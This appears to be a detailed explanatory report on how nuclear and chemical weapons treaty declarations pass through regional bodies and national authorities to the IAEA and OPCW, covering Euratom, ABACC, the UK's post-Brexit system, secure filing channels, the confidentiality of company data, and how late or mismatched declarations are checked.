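INFCIRC/193 required Euratom and the IAEA to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication, but for years both sent inspectors to do the same work. IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors take measurements at some plants and worked with them as a joint team at others.

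Two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, described the results in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995). One uranium fuel plant took up 450 days of IAEA inspectors' time a year, and one plant that made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium took up 650. In 1990 the IAEA collected more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assumed that Euratom took at least as many, although about half the combined number would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

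In September 1991 the two organisations set up a working group, and on 28 April 1992 their leaders signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". At an ordinary power reactor, for example, a single inspector from either organisation could carry out the quarterly inspections. The two would also share laboratories, equipment and training.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board that a genuine partnership with Euratom was acceptable, but delegating the IAEA's tasks to it was not. The IAEA therefore had to be able to trust evidence it hadn't collected itself. Euratom staff could install and remove surveillance cameras, for instance, but the cameras came in sealed units with devices that recorded where they had been. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

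The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Two large plants had closed in the meantime, so the partnership accounts for only part of the drop. The figures for individual plants are more convincing. At a German uranium fuel plant, the effort fell from 450 person-days to 65. Thorstensen and Chitumbo counted only the IAEA's time, so their figures don't show how much time Euratom saved.

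### Why Argentina and Brazil opened their plants to each other

In 1990 Argentina and Brazil both had advanced nuclear programmes, and neither had joined the NPT. Their agreements with the IAEA were an older type that covered particular plants and materials rather than a country's whole programme, so each government had reason to wonder what the other was doing.

The presidents of Brazil and Argentina began to improve relations in the mid-1980s, including at a 1985 meeting in Puerto Iguazú. In November 1990 the countries created a common accounting system and began to inspect each other's plants, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC.

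Reciprocity probably made this acceptable, since each country got to see the other's plants in return for opening its own. Both could also keep their technology. The preamble to ABACC's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, the four-party agreement with the IAEA, repeats that both countries keep their right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions but kept the option of nuclear propulsion, for example in submarines.

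The four parties signed in December 1991, and the agreement took effect in March 1994. It requires the same kind of full IAEA safeguards as the NPT. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as sufficient for both.

ABACC didn't replace the national authorities. Argentina and Brazil still have to run their own accounting systems, which ABACC checks. Its staff warn against mistaking it for a "binational safeguards authority" (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, *Three Decades of ABACC*, 2024).

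Each country supplies about 50 inspectors, who work for ABACC when it needs them. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, where they compare the plant's records with its reports, count and measure material, take samples and check seals. They write up their conclusions, which ABACC's permanent staff then evaluate. An unresolved discrepancy can go to ABACC's commission, which informs the government concerned.

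In 2023 ABACC carried out about 167 inspections and visits at 76 facilities. These took 874 inspector-days, or about five each, including travel and preparation.

ABACC supplements each government's own checks with inspectors from the neighbouring country, which would be among the first to suffer if the accounts were false. The inspectors therefore have a strong reason to look carefully, and their government gets first-hand knowledge of the other's plants.

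However, this incentive depends on some remaining distrust between the two governments. If they both wanted to overlook a problem, ABACC would be a poor safeguard, because it answers to both. Its inspections also mainly test what the countries have declared, so they are less useful against a secret plant. The IAEA helps guard against collusion because, under the four-party agreement, each agency reaches its own findings, although they work jointly where they can.

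### The United Kingdom builds its own system

When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it needed new agreements with the IAEA, its own regulations and an office to receive the accounts. It signed the agreements on 7 June 2018. The regulations took effect on 31 December 2020 and gave the job of receiving the accounts to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security.

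The British government wanted the new system to be as thorough as Euratom's, which meant going beyond what the IAEA agreements required. The energy department's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) gives the original forecast, a net cost of £63 million over ten years at 2017 prices. The government paid for the first 15 months. Since April 2022, ONR has recovered most of its costs from operators.

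Costs to companies were probably higher than expected. The forecast for all businesses together was about £0.1 million a year, but most operators that gave DESNZ a figure estimated that they had each spent £400,000 to £900,000 over two and a half years. Even the lowest of these amounts is more than the forecast for the whole industry over that period. The comparison is rough, because some operators may have included ONR's fees, which the forecast left out.

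The workload is too large for a small office with spreadsheets. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, Britain has 67 material balance areas, and more than 130 universities, research centres and small businesses under lighter rules. In 2025 ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports with about 500,000 lines of data. It also carried out 20 inspections of its own and hosted 31 by the IAEA.

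The system met its main obligations, but the regulations had several faults. Some rules, such as those for uranium mines, had no use in Britain. ONR could set special accounting rules for a plant but had no power to withdraw them, and by 2023 it had never set any. Operators also complained that the accounting plans they had to write took a lot of work and that ONR's expectations were unclear. This problem seems to have lasted, since ONR found gaps in both plans it assessed in 2025.

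Some deadlines left no time for an intermediary. An operator had 30 days to tell ONR about certain changes to a plant's design, but the UK had to inform the IAEA within the same 30 days, so an operator that took all 30 could make the country late. The government first proposed to cut the operators' time to 15 days, but settled on 23 after they objected. This gives ONR one working week to check the documents (DESNZ's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2026)).

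A more serious problem is that British plants keep their accounts in a different form from the one the IAEA receives. ONR has to translate the domestic reports, and the translated reports don't always match the records at the site. As of 2025, ONR was still helping the IAEA understand the differences. An inspector who finds a mismatch has to work out whether it comes from the translation or from missing material.

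In 2026 the government decided to remove the leftover Euratom provisions and adopt the IAEA's forms for design information. It planned to bring the changes into force from July 2026, and operators get three years to switch. The new forms should make design information easier to compare, but they don't by themselves fix the differences in the accounts.

### Independence, cost and duplicated work

| | Euratom | ABACC | United Kingdom since 2021 |
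|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects besides the IAEA | European Commission staff | Inspectors from the other country, and national authorities | ONR |
| Independence from the operator's government | High: no single government controls the Commission | Fairly high, unless both governments agree to overlook a problem | Low: ONR is a national body, though separate from the ministry |
| Known effort or cost | About 1,200 IAEA person-days a year by the mid-1990s, on top of Euratom's own | 874 inspector-days in 2023, on top of the IAEA's | £63 million forecast over ten years |
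| Main duplication | Two inspectorates at the same plants | Up to three bodies check the same accounts | Reports in two formats |

Independence matters because the IAEA must assume that if a government diverts material, its national authority is helping, as Cooley and Moran point out in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. This limits how far the IAEA can rely on a national authority's inspection records, however competent the authority's staff are.

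The assumption is less plausible for the Commission, since a government that wanted to hide material would have to deceive it or win its cooperation. Despite this degree of independence, the IAEA did not accept Euratom's findings as a substitute for its own.

Britain lost some outside scrutiny when it left Euratom. Euratom's system covered British civil plants generally, but the IAEA has selected only four British facilities for inspection. Most of the others now appear to have no regular foreign inspectors. The consequences for the NPT are limited because Britain already has nuclear weapons, but the same change would matter much more in a country without them.

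The cost figures measure different things, so they can't show which system is cheapest. They do suggest that a regional body suits small countries, which can share specialist inspectors, laboratories and software. Britain had to pay for these alone, even though it could copy most of the rules.

The timing of inspections also affects how much an intermediary adds. Cooley and Moran argue that an authority's inspection is most valuable before it submits the accounts, when it can still correct them. Inspecting alongside the IAEA saves the operator a second visit but adds little assurance. Euratom's partnership with the IAEA therefore made inspections cheaper but didn't necessarily make the Commission's reports more accurate.

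## Electronic filing and secure channels

Companies report to the national authority through one system, and the authority reports to the OPCW or the IAEA through another, each with its own software, accounts and security rules. A government can therefore collect data from companies online and still send its national declaration by diplomatic pouch.

### Web-DESI in the United States

American chemical companies can file online through a system called Web-DESI. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Web-DESI account instructions*, a company must first send a letter in which the owner, the operator or a senior manager certifies each person who may have an account. Those people must also sign the letter. Each letter covers a single plant site, so a company with three sites has to send three letters.

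Every user gets a personal account, which they may not share even with a supervisor. BIS assigns each account one of three levels: view, edit, or edit and submit. A chemist can therefore enter figures that only a manager can submit. Each site also has a password that its authorised users share. Employees who leave will still know it, which is one reason for companies to follow BIS's advice to check regularly who has an account.

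An online filing has the same legal force as a paper one. It must contain the same information, and BIS holds the company and the person who submits it responsible as if the owner or a senior manager had signed it. An employee with the right to submit can therefore bind the company, which probably explains why BIS wants a manager's signature before it opens the account. The filing is complete once the user transmits it, and BIS then confirms receipt.

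A company can also let a third party, such as a consultant, file for it. The consultant needs a separate letter for each site it represents.

### The British portal

In Britain, the national authority starts the process by putting a declaration form for each known site into the online "workbasket" of the site's main contact. The main contact and a "legal contact", usually someone like the company secretary, both get an email with the deadline. The legal contact also learns which colleague has to file, so if the main contact leaves or ignores the email, someone else at the organisation knows that a declaration is due.

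According to the UK government's April 2025 guide, users create their own accounts in a few minutes, and the authority links each account to a site. If the organisation has filed before, the form already contains the details of its site and plants, as well as last year's suppliers and customers. Some companies have more than 100 suppliers and customers.

The British authority can therefore see parts of the supply chain that the OPCW can't. It could also easily find companies that have never filed a declaration by comparing these lists with its own register.

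The portal accepts a declaration only once the user has completed every required field and the quantities add up. Officials can't see drafts, but they review every declaration after submission and can return it for changes. The company can't reopen a submitted declaration without asking them.

Pre-filled forms save work and prevent typing errors in addresses. They also make it easy to leave last year's information in place, and an automatic check won't detect that a listed customer stopped buying in March.

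### Software for preparing national declarations

For years, many national authorities prepared their chemical declarations with EDNA, a program that the OPCW supplied. Version 2.5 covered Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, other chemical production facilities and aggregate national data, but not Schedule 1. It ran on an ordinary Windows computer, and the authority was responsible for protecting the data and any backups. The OPCW gave the program on CD-ROM to members' representatives in The Hague, sent it by post or let authorities download it.

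EDNA could export a declaration as an electronic file, but the authority still needed a secure way to deliver it, so authorities sent many electronic declarations to The Hague on disc. The OPCW has since replaced EDNA with the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS), whose launch it reported on its *Electronic Declarations* news page.

The IAEA's equivalent for Additional Protocol declarations is Protocol Reporter, which states get free of charge. The third version, released in 2016, was the first to have separate modes for contributors and the state authority, as Kovacic and colleagues explain. A site manager can describe a building or research project without knowing much about the protocol, and the authority then reviews the entries and assembles the declaration.

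*Additional Protocol (AP) Protocol Reporter Version 3.0 (PR3) System Requirements Specification (SRS)* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2014) required that Protocol Reporter work on a computer with no network connection and that states be able to ask for its source code. Both requirements should reassure a government that doesn't want foreign software sending data from its computers.

The specification also separated information for the IAEA from notes for the government's own use. For example, an official could record why a laboratory seemed doubtful, and the program would leave the note out of the exported and printed versions. The program would warn the official about an incomplete declaration but still allow the export, so a state facing a deadline could send what it had. The British portal, by contrast, makes companies fix errors before they submit.

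Protocol Reporter left the method of delivery to the state. The specification mentions couriers, email, paper, discs, flash drives and file uploads.

### One submission to the IAEA

The IAEA now prefers states to send safeguards information through the State Declarations Portal, a website it launched in May 2017. Before that, states sent it by post, fax, email, USB stick and several other routes, and officials didn't always know which to use. *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel*, by Murray, Mock and colleagues, describes how the IAEA protects what states send.

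The portal relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. Each user has a public key, which they can share, and a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also use the private key to create a digital signature, which others check with the public key.

Suppose an official wants to send a monthly report on nuclear material:

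1. The official opens the portal over an encrypted connection. The website's certificate shows that it belongs to the IAEA, which protects against a fake site set up to steal login details.
2. The official logs in with a PIN and a one-time password from a small hardware token. The token generates a new password every 60 seconds, and each password works only once. A thief would need both the PIN and the token.
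3. On their own computer, the official encrypts the report with the IAEA's public key. Anyone who intercepts the file will be unable to read it. The portal rejects unencrypted files, so the official can't send one by mistake.
4. The official signs the report with their own private key. This protects against forgery and against changes on the way. It also makes it hard for the official to deny having sent the report.
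5. The official uploads the file, which passes through the IAEA's public-facing server and its internal network. Several servers may store it along the way, but it stays encrypted.
6. The IAEA decrypts the file only inside the safeguards department's secure network, then checks the signature. An intruder who broke into the public website would find only encrypted reports.

The portal also records the state's name, the user's identity, the date and a description of the submission. These details aren't part of the encrypted file, so officials should probably keep sensitive information out of the description.

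When the IAEA replies, it encrypts the files with the recipients' public keys and signs the package with its own private key. It can send a reply to one user in a country or to all users there.

Murray and colleagues call this "end-to-end" encryption, but it starts at the national authority, not at the plant. The authority has to read the operator's figures to check them, and it can also change them. Its signature shows the IAEA which official sent the report, but not whether the figures match what the operator filed. A hacker who breaks into the authority's computers may also be able to read the data before encryption.

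Facility operators can also use the portal, in what Murray and colleagues call a "siloed manner". This presumably means that an operator can prepare or submit its own information without seeing other companies' files or the state's correspondence with the IAEA. This separation matters when competitors use the same system.

In the United States, NMMSS, the national database of nuclear material, has used the portal since a decision in June 2022. *Safeguarding the IAEA Communications Process* (Dessaules, Begley and colleagues, 2023) describes a formal process in which US agencies review and approve reports. It says that feedback from the IAEA now arrives almost immediately, and that the portal has significantly reduced false errors in matching shipments with receipts, which staff had to spend time investigating. Some of the paper's authors work for the agencies that run NMMSS, so this is the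 users' own assessment, but they are well placed to know whether they have fewer errors to investigate.

### The same journey through SIX

The OPCW's channel is the Secure Information Exchange, or SIX, which opened in July 2014. It also uses public and private keys, but the government has more to arrange beforehand. The current rules are in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025):

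1. The government names up to four users and sends the OPCW their job titles and contact details. The head of the national authority or another authorised person signs the form, which makes it harder for an outsider to obtain an account.
2. Each user creates a pair of keys and sends the OPCW the public one, together with a short code called a "fingerprint" that identifies it. Both sides must check that the keys they receive are genuine. Otherwise, an impostor could substitute their own key and read whatever the sender encrypted with it.
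3. To send a declaration, the user signs the file and encrypts it with the OPCW's public key. As with the IAEA's portal, this protects against forgery, alteration and eavesdropping.
4. The user logs in with a password and a second code, which they receive by email or on a phone, and uploads the file. The second code protects the account if someone steals the password.
5. SIX confirms the upload on screen, tells the OPCW that a file is waiting, and emails the user when the OPCW has downloaded it.
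6. An OPCW employee decrypts the file and confirms this by email, with a copy to the country's permanent representative, its ambassador to the OPCW. The user then knows that the file arrived in readable form. The copy could also alert the ambassador to a declaration that the government never meant to send.

A code sent by email is less secure than a hardware token because a hacker may already control the official's mailbox. But the hacker would also need the password to log in, and the official's private key to forge a signature or read documents from the OPCW.

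SIX users have to replace their keys when they expire, because the OPCW won't send them anything through the system until it has a valid key. The message that accompanies a file isn't encrypted, so users have to keep classified details out of it. If a user changes jobs, the government must tell the OPCW to close the account.

SIX also makes it clearer when a declaration arrived. Under the original terms, set out in the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014), a declaration counted as submitted when it was successfully uploaded, and a state didn't breach its deadline if a fault in SIX prevented the upload. The 2025 terms count the "first successful transmission" and don't repeat the assurance about faults, so waiting until the last evening is riskier.

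### How many states use them

More states use the IAEA's portal than SIX, although SIX is almost three years older:

| | SIX | State Declarations Portal |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2014 | May 2017 |
| Earlier figures | 67 states and 124 users (30 April 2025) | 94 states and 284 users (mid-2021) |
| Latest figures | 69 states and 137 users (21 April 2026) | 127 states, the European Commission and ABACC (end of June 2025) |

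The latest SIX figures come from the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). Only about 36 percent of the Convention's 193 members have registered, but many members have little or nothing to declare, so the share of declarations filed through SIX is more informative. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received 72 annual declarations on activities in 2025, 42 of them (58 percent) through SIX.

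A year earlier the share was 52 percent, or 40 declarations out of 77. The rise in share overstates the growth in use of SIX, which carried only two more declarations than before. The share rose partly because the total was smaller. The 2026 count also stopped nine days earlier in the year.

The OPCW also uses SIX to send documents to governments. In 2025 it sent notes about mismatched trade figures to 44 states and redacted declarations to 35. Eleven of its designated laboratories also use the system.

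The IAEA's newest count, in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), is 127 states, about two thirds of the 191 that have safeguards agreements in force. Some of the rest may not need their own accounts to file accounting reports, because the European Commission files these for EU members.

A state that has joined the portal may still send some documents by other means. By mid-2021, four years after the launch, the IAEA had received 3,551 submissions through the portal. In 2020 alone it had registered 23,682 official communications from member states. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the portal clearly carried only a small part of the traffic at that time. The IAEA reports steady growth since then but gives no newer total.

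Nuclear authorities probably had more reason to switch. Many of them exchange documents with the IAEA far more often than a chemical authority does with the OPCW, so they quickly recover the time it takes to learn the system.

### Why some declarations still travel by pouch

Before SIX, the only authorised way to give the OPCW classified information, whether on paper or disc, was in person. The national authority usually sent the declaration to the country's mission to the OPCW in a diplomatic pouch, a sealed bag that other governments may not open. A diplomat then took the declaration to the OPCW's staff.

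States that submit declarations late must explain why in a questionnaire. In 2014, "logistical difficulties" in getting the declaration to The Hague were among the most common reasons. The OPCW still warns that sending declarations by diplomatic pouch can cause delays. These delays also hold up its work evaluating declarations and planning inspections.

The OPCW doesn't say how long a pouch usually takes. If it took a week, an authority on the American timetable would have to finish its checks by 24 March instead of 31 March, losing more than a fifth of the 31 days between the companies' deadline and its own.

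Slow delivery explains only some of the lateness. By 30 April 2025, a month after the deadline, the OPCW had received 77 declarations for 2024, so at least 13 of the 90 states with something to declare were still late. A diplomatic pouch is unlikely to take that long. These governments more likely had trouble collecting the data or getting the declaration approved, and SIX wouldn't solve either problem.

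Slow official channels also tempt people to use insecure ones. Before SIX opened, the OPCW occasionally received confidential information by ordinary post or unencrypted email.

States can keep using the pouch because SIX is optional. The OPCW doesn't publish states' reasons for doing so, but an office with one or two employees may not want to manage keys for a single annual declaration, especially if the person who knows the system is about to move to another post. Some governments may also have rules against putting classified information on a system that an outside body runs.

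The terms of use may put off cautious governments too. The OPCW accepts no liability for losses from using SIX and can withdraw the service at any time. SIX also contains software from other suppliers, which the OPCW doesn't fully control. A government that already runs a regular courier to The Hague may see little reason to accept these conditions.

Training can help with some of this. The OPCW demonstrates SIX in its courses for national authorities, and the IAEA offers a free online course, *State Declarations Portal*, which takes four to eight hours.

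In the nuclear system, deadlines apply to the date a report is sent, so one that spends two weeks in the post isn't necessarily late, but the IAEA still has to wait for the information. If the report is on paper, someone may have to type the figures into a database, which can introduce errors after the state has finished its own checks. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA introduced software that helps its staff extract data from these paper documents.

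## Who may see a company's data

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a declaration on its way to The Hague or Vienna, but many people are entitled to read it before it is sent and after it arrives. For example, a company whose American plant makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, in a year has to declare that figure because it is far above the reporting limit. A competitor could use the figure to estimate the company's market share or spare capacity.

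### The American government's copy

BIS receives the figure first. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* lists 13 kinds of confidential information, including any result that identifies the type or quantity of a chemical a plant produced. The company doesn't have to mark the figure as confidential, because BIS has already decided which fields on its forms are confidential.

That list of fields includes nothing from the form for other discrete organic chemicals, so a company that wants to keep its output of these secret has to say so in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would harm it. The Act also doesn't protect the advance notices that companies file before they ship Schedule 1 chemicals. Export control rules protect export notices, but importers have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records.

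The thiodiglycol figure is fairly well protected against such requests. The Act's confidentiality section exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act. A federal official who wilfully gives the information to an unauthorised person, knowing that the law prohibits it, faces up to five years in prison.

The protection is much weaker inside the government. The State Department reviews the data before sending it abroad. Other federal agencies must receive it "for enforcement of this chapter or any other law", which could include tax, customs or environmental law. The word "shall" in the statute seems to leave BIS no choice. The section doesn't mention intelligence agencies, so it doesn't give them a right to the data or clearly exclude them.

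Congress can also see the figure if the chairman or senior minority-party member of a committee with jurisdiction asks in writing. The government must disclose it in any legal proceeding where it is relevant, while keeping it as confidential as practicable. BIS closes its own penalty hearings to the public unless the judge finds good cause to open them.

Finally, the government can publish the figure if it decides that publication is in the national interest, a term the section doesn't define. The State Department decides case by case with the interagency group. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice, but can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement. If the company objects, it gets a hearing, and the State Department must announce the outcome at least 10 days before the planned release. The agency that wants to publish the information also conducts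 the hearing. The section provides no appeal to a court, although other laws may.

### Classification levels and inspectors

The CWC's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information, and the OPCW (2017) sets out the details in its confidentiality policy. There are three levels:

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the Convention or the interests of a state, company or person | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
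| Protected | Could cause substantial damage | Inspection reports; unpublished information about production processes |
| Highly protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples; process diagrams; customer lists with the quantities sold |

The state that submits a declaration chooses which of these levels applies. The United States marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected", but another country could classify the same kind of information one level higher or lower. Under the OPCW's policy, only the state that supplied the information can agree to lower or remove its classification, so the company has no say. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date.

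A document's classification level determines how staff must handle it. Access depends on a person's duties, so seniority alone doesn't entitle anyone at the OPCW to see the 40-tonne figure. The Secretariat must record each time an employee opens confidential material. It must also tell the United States at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential American data. Where verification allows, it should store the data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

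Inspectors can learn much more than the declaration contains. A site that makes 40 tonnes is above the threshold for routine inspection, and inspectors may need to see process diagrams or sales records to confirm the figure. Most of this material can stay at the plant, where inspectors must treat it as highly protected. They are not allowed to record sensitive information unrelated to compliance, even if they see it by accident.

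To help protect itself during the visit, the company has to tell the American escort team what is confidential. The team can then have irrelevant documents or equipment covered or removed. Inspectors' contracts forbid them to disclose what they learned until five years after they leave the OPCW, but a production method can remain valuable for longer.

The OPCW's director-general can also authorise outside experts and laboratories to see the data they need, after they sign a secrecy agreement. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state may admit an observer from the government that made the accusation. That government is then responsible for the observer's conduct and must have penalties in place for any leaks by the observer.

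### Redacted declarations for other members

Each member of the CWC has a right to the data it needs to be confident that the others are complying. The OPCW calls this an "unquestionable need to know", and a state can't block this access by giving its declaration a higher classification.

The OPCW removes some information and distributes the rest as "redacted declarations". It says it sent them to 35 states through SIX in 2025, in two rounds. Other states may have received them by other routes. The OPCW doesn't explain in its note what it removes, so it is unclear whether a foreign official would see the plant's figure of 40 tonnes, or only that the plant exists and handles thiodiglycol.

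Even the shorter version could be useful to a competitor, especially in a country where the government owns chemical companies. The receiving government must protect the document about as well as it protects its own information of similar sensitivity, and must explain on request how it does so. But national standards differ, and when dozens of governments hold a document, its security depends on the least careful of them. Each government states the highest classification it is willing to receive through SIX, which is a small safeguard.

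Declarations go to other member governments as well as the OPCW so that a country that knows of an undeclared plant in a neighbouring state can notice that it is missing from the declaration.

### What the IAEA keeps to itself

The IAEA's rules on sharing data with other governments are stricter than the CWC's. Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not give information from safeguards to "any State, organization or person". It may give specific information to its governing board and to the staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. The board consists of member governments, so some states can learn details about others, but states have no general right to see declarations, as they do under the CWC.

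A fuel plant's monthly shipments should stay between the operator, its government or regional authority, and the IAEA. The IAEA may, however, publish the approximate amount and type of nuclear material in a country and a list of the facilities that hold it. Under INFCIRC/153, it may publish summarised information on nuclear material only if its board decides to and the states concerned agree.

For the most sensitive design information, the state can ask the IAEA to examine the documents on the state's territory rather than in Vienna. The documents normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal so inspectors can consult them again. This keeps them out of the IAEA's files but makes them less convenient to compare with other evidence.

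A state's Additional Protocol also commits the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The regime must include conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches, and the board must review it periodically.

Operators have fewer rights to information than their governments do. After an inspection, the IAEA sends the results to the state authority, and the operator learns what inspectors concluded about its accounts only if the authority chooses to pass this on.

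### Marking, handling rules and penalties

The rules in the Confidentiality Annex apply to the OPCW and to what states receive from it, so each country also needs its own rules for the data it collects. Tanzman and Kellman proposed a set of them in 2000, arguing that companies would report more willingly if they trusted the government with their secrets. Their proposals compare with later practice and with the laws they surveyed as follows:

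| Proposal | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Mark confidential information in a way that fits the OPCW's levels | United States, through its list of form fields and its policy of marking facility data "protected" |
| Teach companies to identify and protect their secrets, including with trial declarations | Partly: the US rules explain what counts as confidential, but don't provide for trial declarations |
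| Limit access to people who need the information, and record who received it | The OPCW does both; the US confidentiality rules don't require such a record |
| Let the company object before the government releases its data, and possibly appeal | United States, but with no appeal in the confidentiality section |
| Punish officials who leak | Prison terms of up to 2 years in Britain and 10 in South Africa (as of 2000), and 5 in the United States |
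| Fine OPCW staff who leak | The US Act applies its confidentiality section to them |

The Act and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Confidential Business Information* rules are both older than the Beijing paper, so the United States can't have taken these ideas from it. Some of what Tanzman and Kellman recommended to other countries was already in American law.

Immunity from national courts also weakens the penalty for OPCW staff, because an American prosecutor would first need the OPCW to waive that immunity.

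The countries in the survey differed most over who else in the government could use the data. In Germany, an authority that received it could use it only for the purpose it was sent for. Canada treated it as privileged and allowed disclosure mainly for carrying out the Convention or in a public safety emergency. Britain's exceptions were wider and included any criminal investigation and the enforcement of import and export controls. Under the British rule, the tax authorities could presumably use the thiodiglycol figure in a fraud case but not in an ordinary audit. The American phrase "any other law" seems to allow both uses.

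### Leaks and attempted break-ins

The OPCW is an obvious target for spies. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers that April. It said it had caught them with equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to the headquarters, and had stopped the operation before it succeeded.

Insiders have also leaked documents. After internal papers about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public in 2019, an OPCW investigation concluded that two former officials had broken their duty of confidentiality. The same kind of secrecy agreement protects companies' declarations, although these papers concerned a war zone.

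The IAEA had a smaller breach in 2012, when hackers published the contact details of nuclear experts. The agency said the hackers had taken the details from an old server that was no longer in use.

Governments have made mistakes of their own, such as sending the OPCW confidential documents by ordinary post. These cases are weak evidence of how often companies' data leak, because a company may never find out that a competitor has seen its figures, and an agency that discovers a leak has reasons not to publicise it.

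If someone reports a breach at the OPCW, the director-general investigates and can discipline staff. A special commission can settle confidentiality disputes involving states. A company whose secret has leaked would probably need its government to take up the case.

### Does the intermediary protect the company?

Whether a company benefits from reporting through its government depends mainly on what the company does. Reporting this way protects a trader's data, because the OPCW receives its figures only as part of a national total. Most of the organisations that file in Britain are protected in the same way.

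The thiodiglycol plant gets much less protection. Its government passes the site's details and the 40-tonne figure to the OPCW without removing anything important, and the OPCW then circulates a redacted version. The government's own copies add places where hackers could steal the figure or careless employees could leak it. An intruder at BIS could also find the traders' reports, which the OPCW doesn't have, so the national database may be a more valuable target for commercial espionage than the OPCW's.

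Reporting through the US government gives the plant a body it can hold to account. The plant can object before the government publishes its data, and it can sue the government over trade secrets lost through an inspector's actions. If it reported directly to the OPCW, it would deal with an organisation that has immunity and whose policy gives rights over classification to states.

A company's own government might still learn the figure if the company reported it directly to the OPCW. A government that has to escort inspectors and answer the OPCW's questions would want to know what the plant had declared. It may also have much of the information already, from tax returns, environmental permits or customs records.

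The extra exposure comes from having precise figures in one place and letting other agencies use them for unrelated purposes. This is a particular risk for a company whose government owns a competitor or uses regulation to punish its critics. OPCW classification does little to reduce the risk, because the government holds the original. A rule like Germany's, which limits use of the data to the purpose for which it was collected, would help where courts can enforce it and would leave the declaration to the OPCW unchanged.

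## How the OPCW and the IAEA test what a state reports

The easiest check for staff at the OPCW and the IAEA is whether a state has submitted its declaration. When one arrives, they have only the government's word for its contents, but they can compare it with what other countries have declared and send inspectors to some of the sites.

### Late and missing declarations

The OPCW doesn't know exactly which states owe it an annual declaration, because a state with nothing to declare has no duty to file.

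OPCW staff look for missing declarations by checking which states filed the year before. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 83 states had declared activities for 2024 by 31 May 2025, two months after the deadline. Staff contacted eight others that had declared activities for 2023 but not for 2024. Staff can't use this comparison to find a state that has overlooked its plants from the start, because there is no earlier filing to compare. Only Tonga had yet to submit the initial declaration that every member must make.

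Seven more states filed over the following ten months. Of the 21 late declarations for 2024, 10 arrived within 30 days of the deadline and the other 11 took longer. Belgium was a day late, while Kuwait was a year late and filed on 30 March 2026, one day before its next declaration was due. The OPCW lists Schedule 2 plant sites among Kuwait's entries, so it waited a year for Kuwait's 2024 figures in one of the more sensitive categories.

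By 31 March 2026, 66 states had declared activities for 2025, three fewer than at the same point a year earlier. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the OPCW that they might be late. States are more punctual with their plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. Of the 37 states that had plans to declare for 2026, 35 met the November deadline. Countries with such plants tend to have a larger chemical industry and probably a more experienced national authority.

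The IAEA has had similar trouble with declarations under the Additional Protocol. It normally publishes only a summary of its yearly findings, but the full report is available for one year, 2019 (*The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019*, 2020). That year, 113 states sent these declarations, about 80 percent of those that should have. Another 23 sent none, and 16 of those had never sent one. Most of the 23 had small quantities protocols and therefore little nuclear material. But 18 states sent their declarations significantly late, and five of these had at least one nuclear facility.

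Late filing is poor evidence of cheating, because a government that wants to hide a plant has good reason to file on time and avoid attention. The harm from late filing is mostly practical. For example, nobody can compare a country's reported trade with its partner's if the partner hasn't filed.

### When two countries' trade figures disagree

In the earlier invented example, an American trader exported 59.8 tonnes of thionyl chloride to Mexico in 2025, and the United States declared this to the OPCW as a national total. If Mexico declares that it imported only 35 tonnes from the United States, the 24.8-tonne difference between the two declarations is a transfer discrepancy.

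There are many innocent ways for this to happen:

- **Reporting limits.** The trader sold 35 tonnes to one Mexican company and 24.8 to another. If Mexico asks only importers of more than 30 tonnes to report, the second company doesn't count.
- **Dates.** A shipment left Texas in late December and cleared Mexican customs in January, so the two countries put it in different years.
- **Destination.** Some of the chemical was only passing through Mexico on its way to Guatemala, but the exporter recorded the first stop.
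- **Mixtures.** One country counted the weight of a whole mixture and the other only the chemical in it.
- **Customs codes.** The importer entered the goods under the code for a different product.
- **Ignorance.** The second Mexican buyer doesn't know that the Convention exists.

The remaining possibility is that someone diverted the chemical.

The OPCW can't tell which of these explanations is right, because it has only two national totals and no company names, so it has to ask both governments. BIS can look up the trader's report, ask for the shipping documents and pass the buyers' names to the Mexican authority, which can then question them. If the cause was a late December shipment, the missing 24.8 tonnes should appear in Mexico's figures for 2026. If the second buyer had never heard of the Convention, Mexico has found another company that needs to file declarations.

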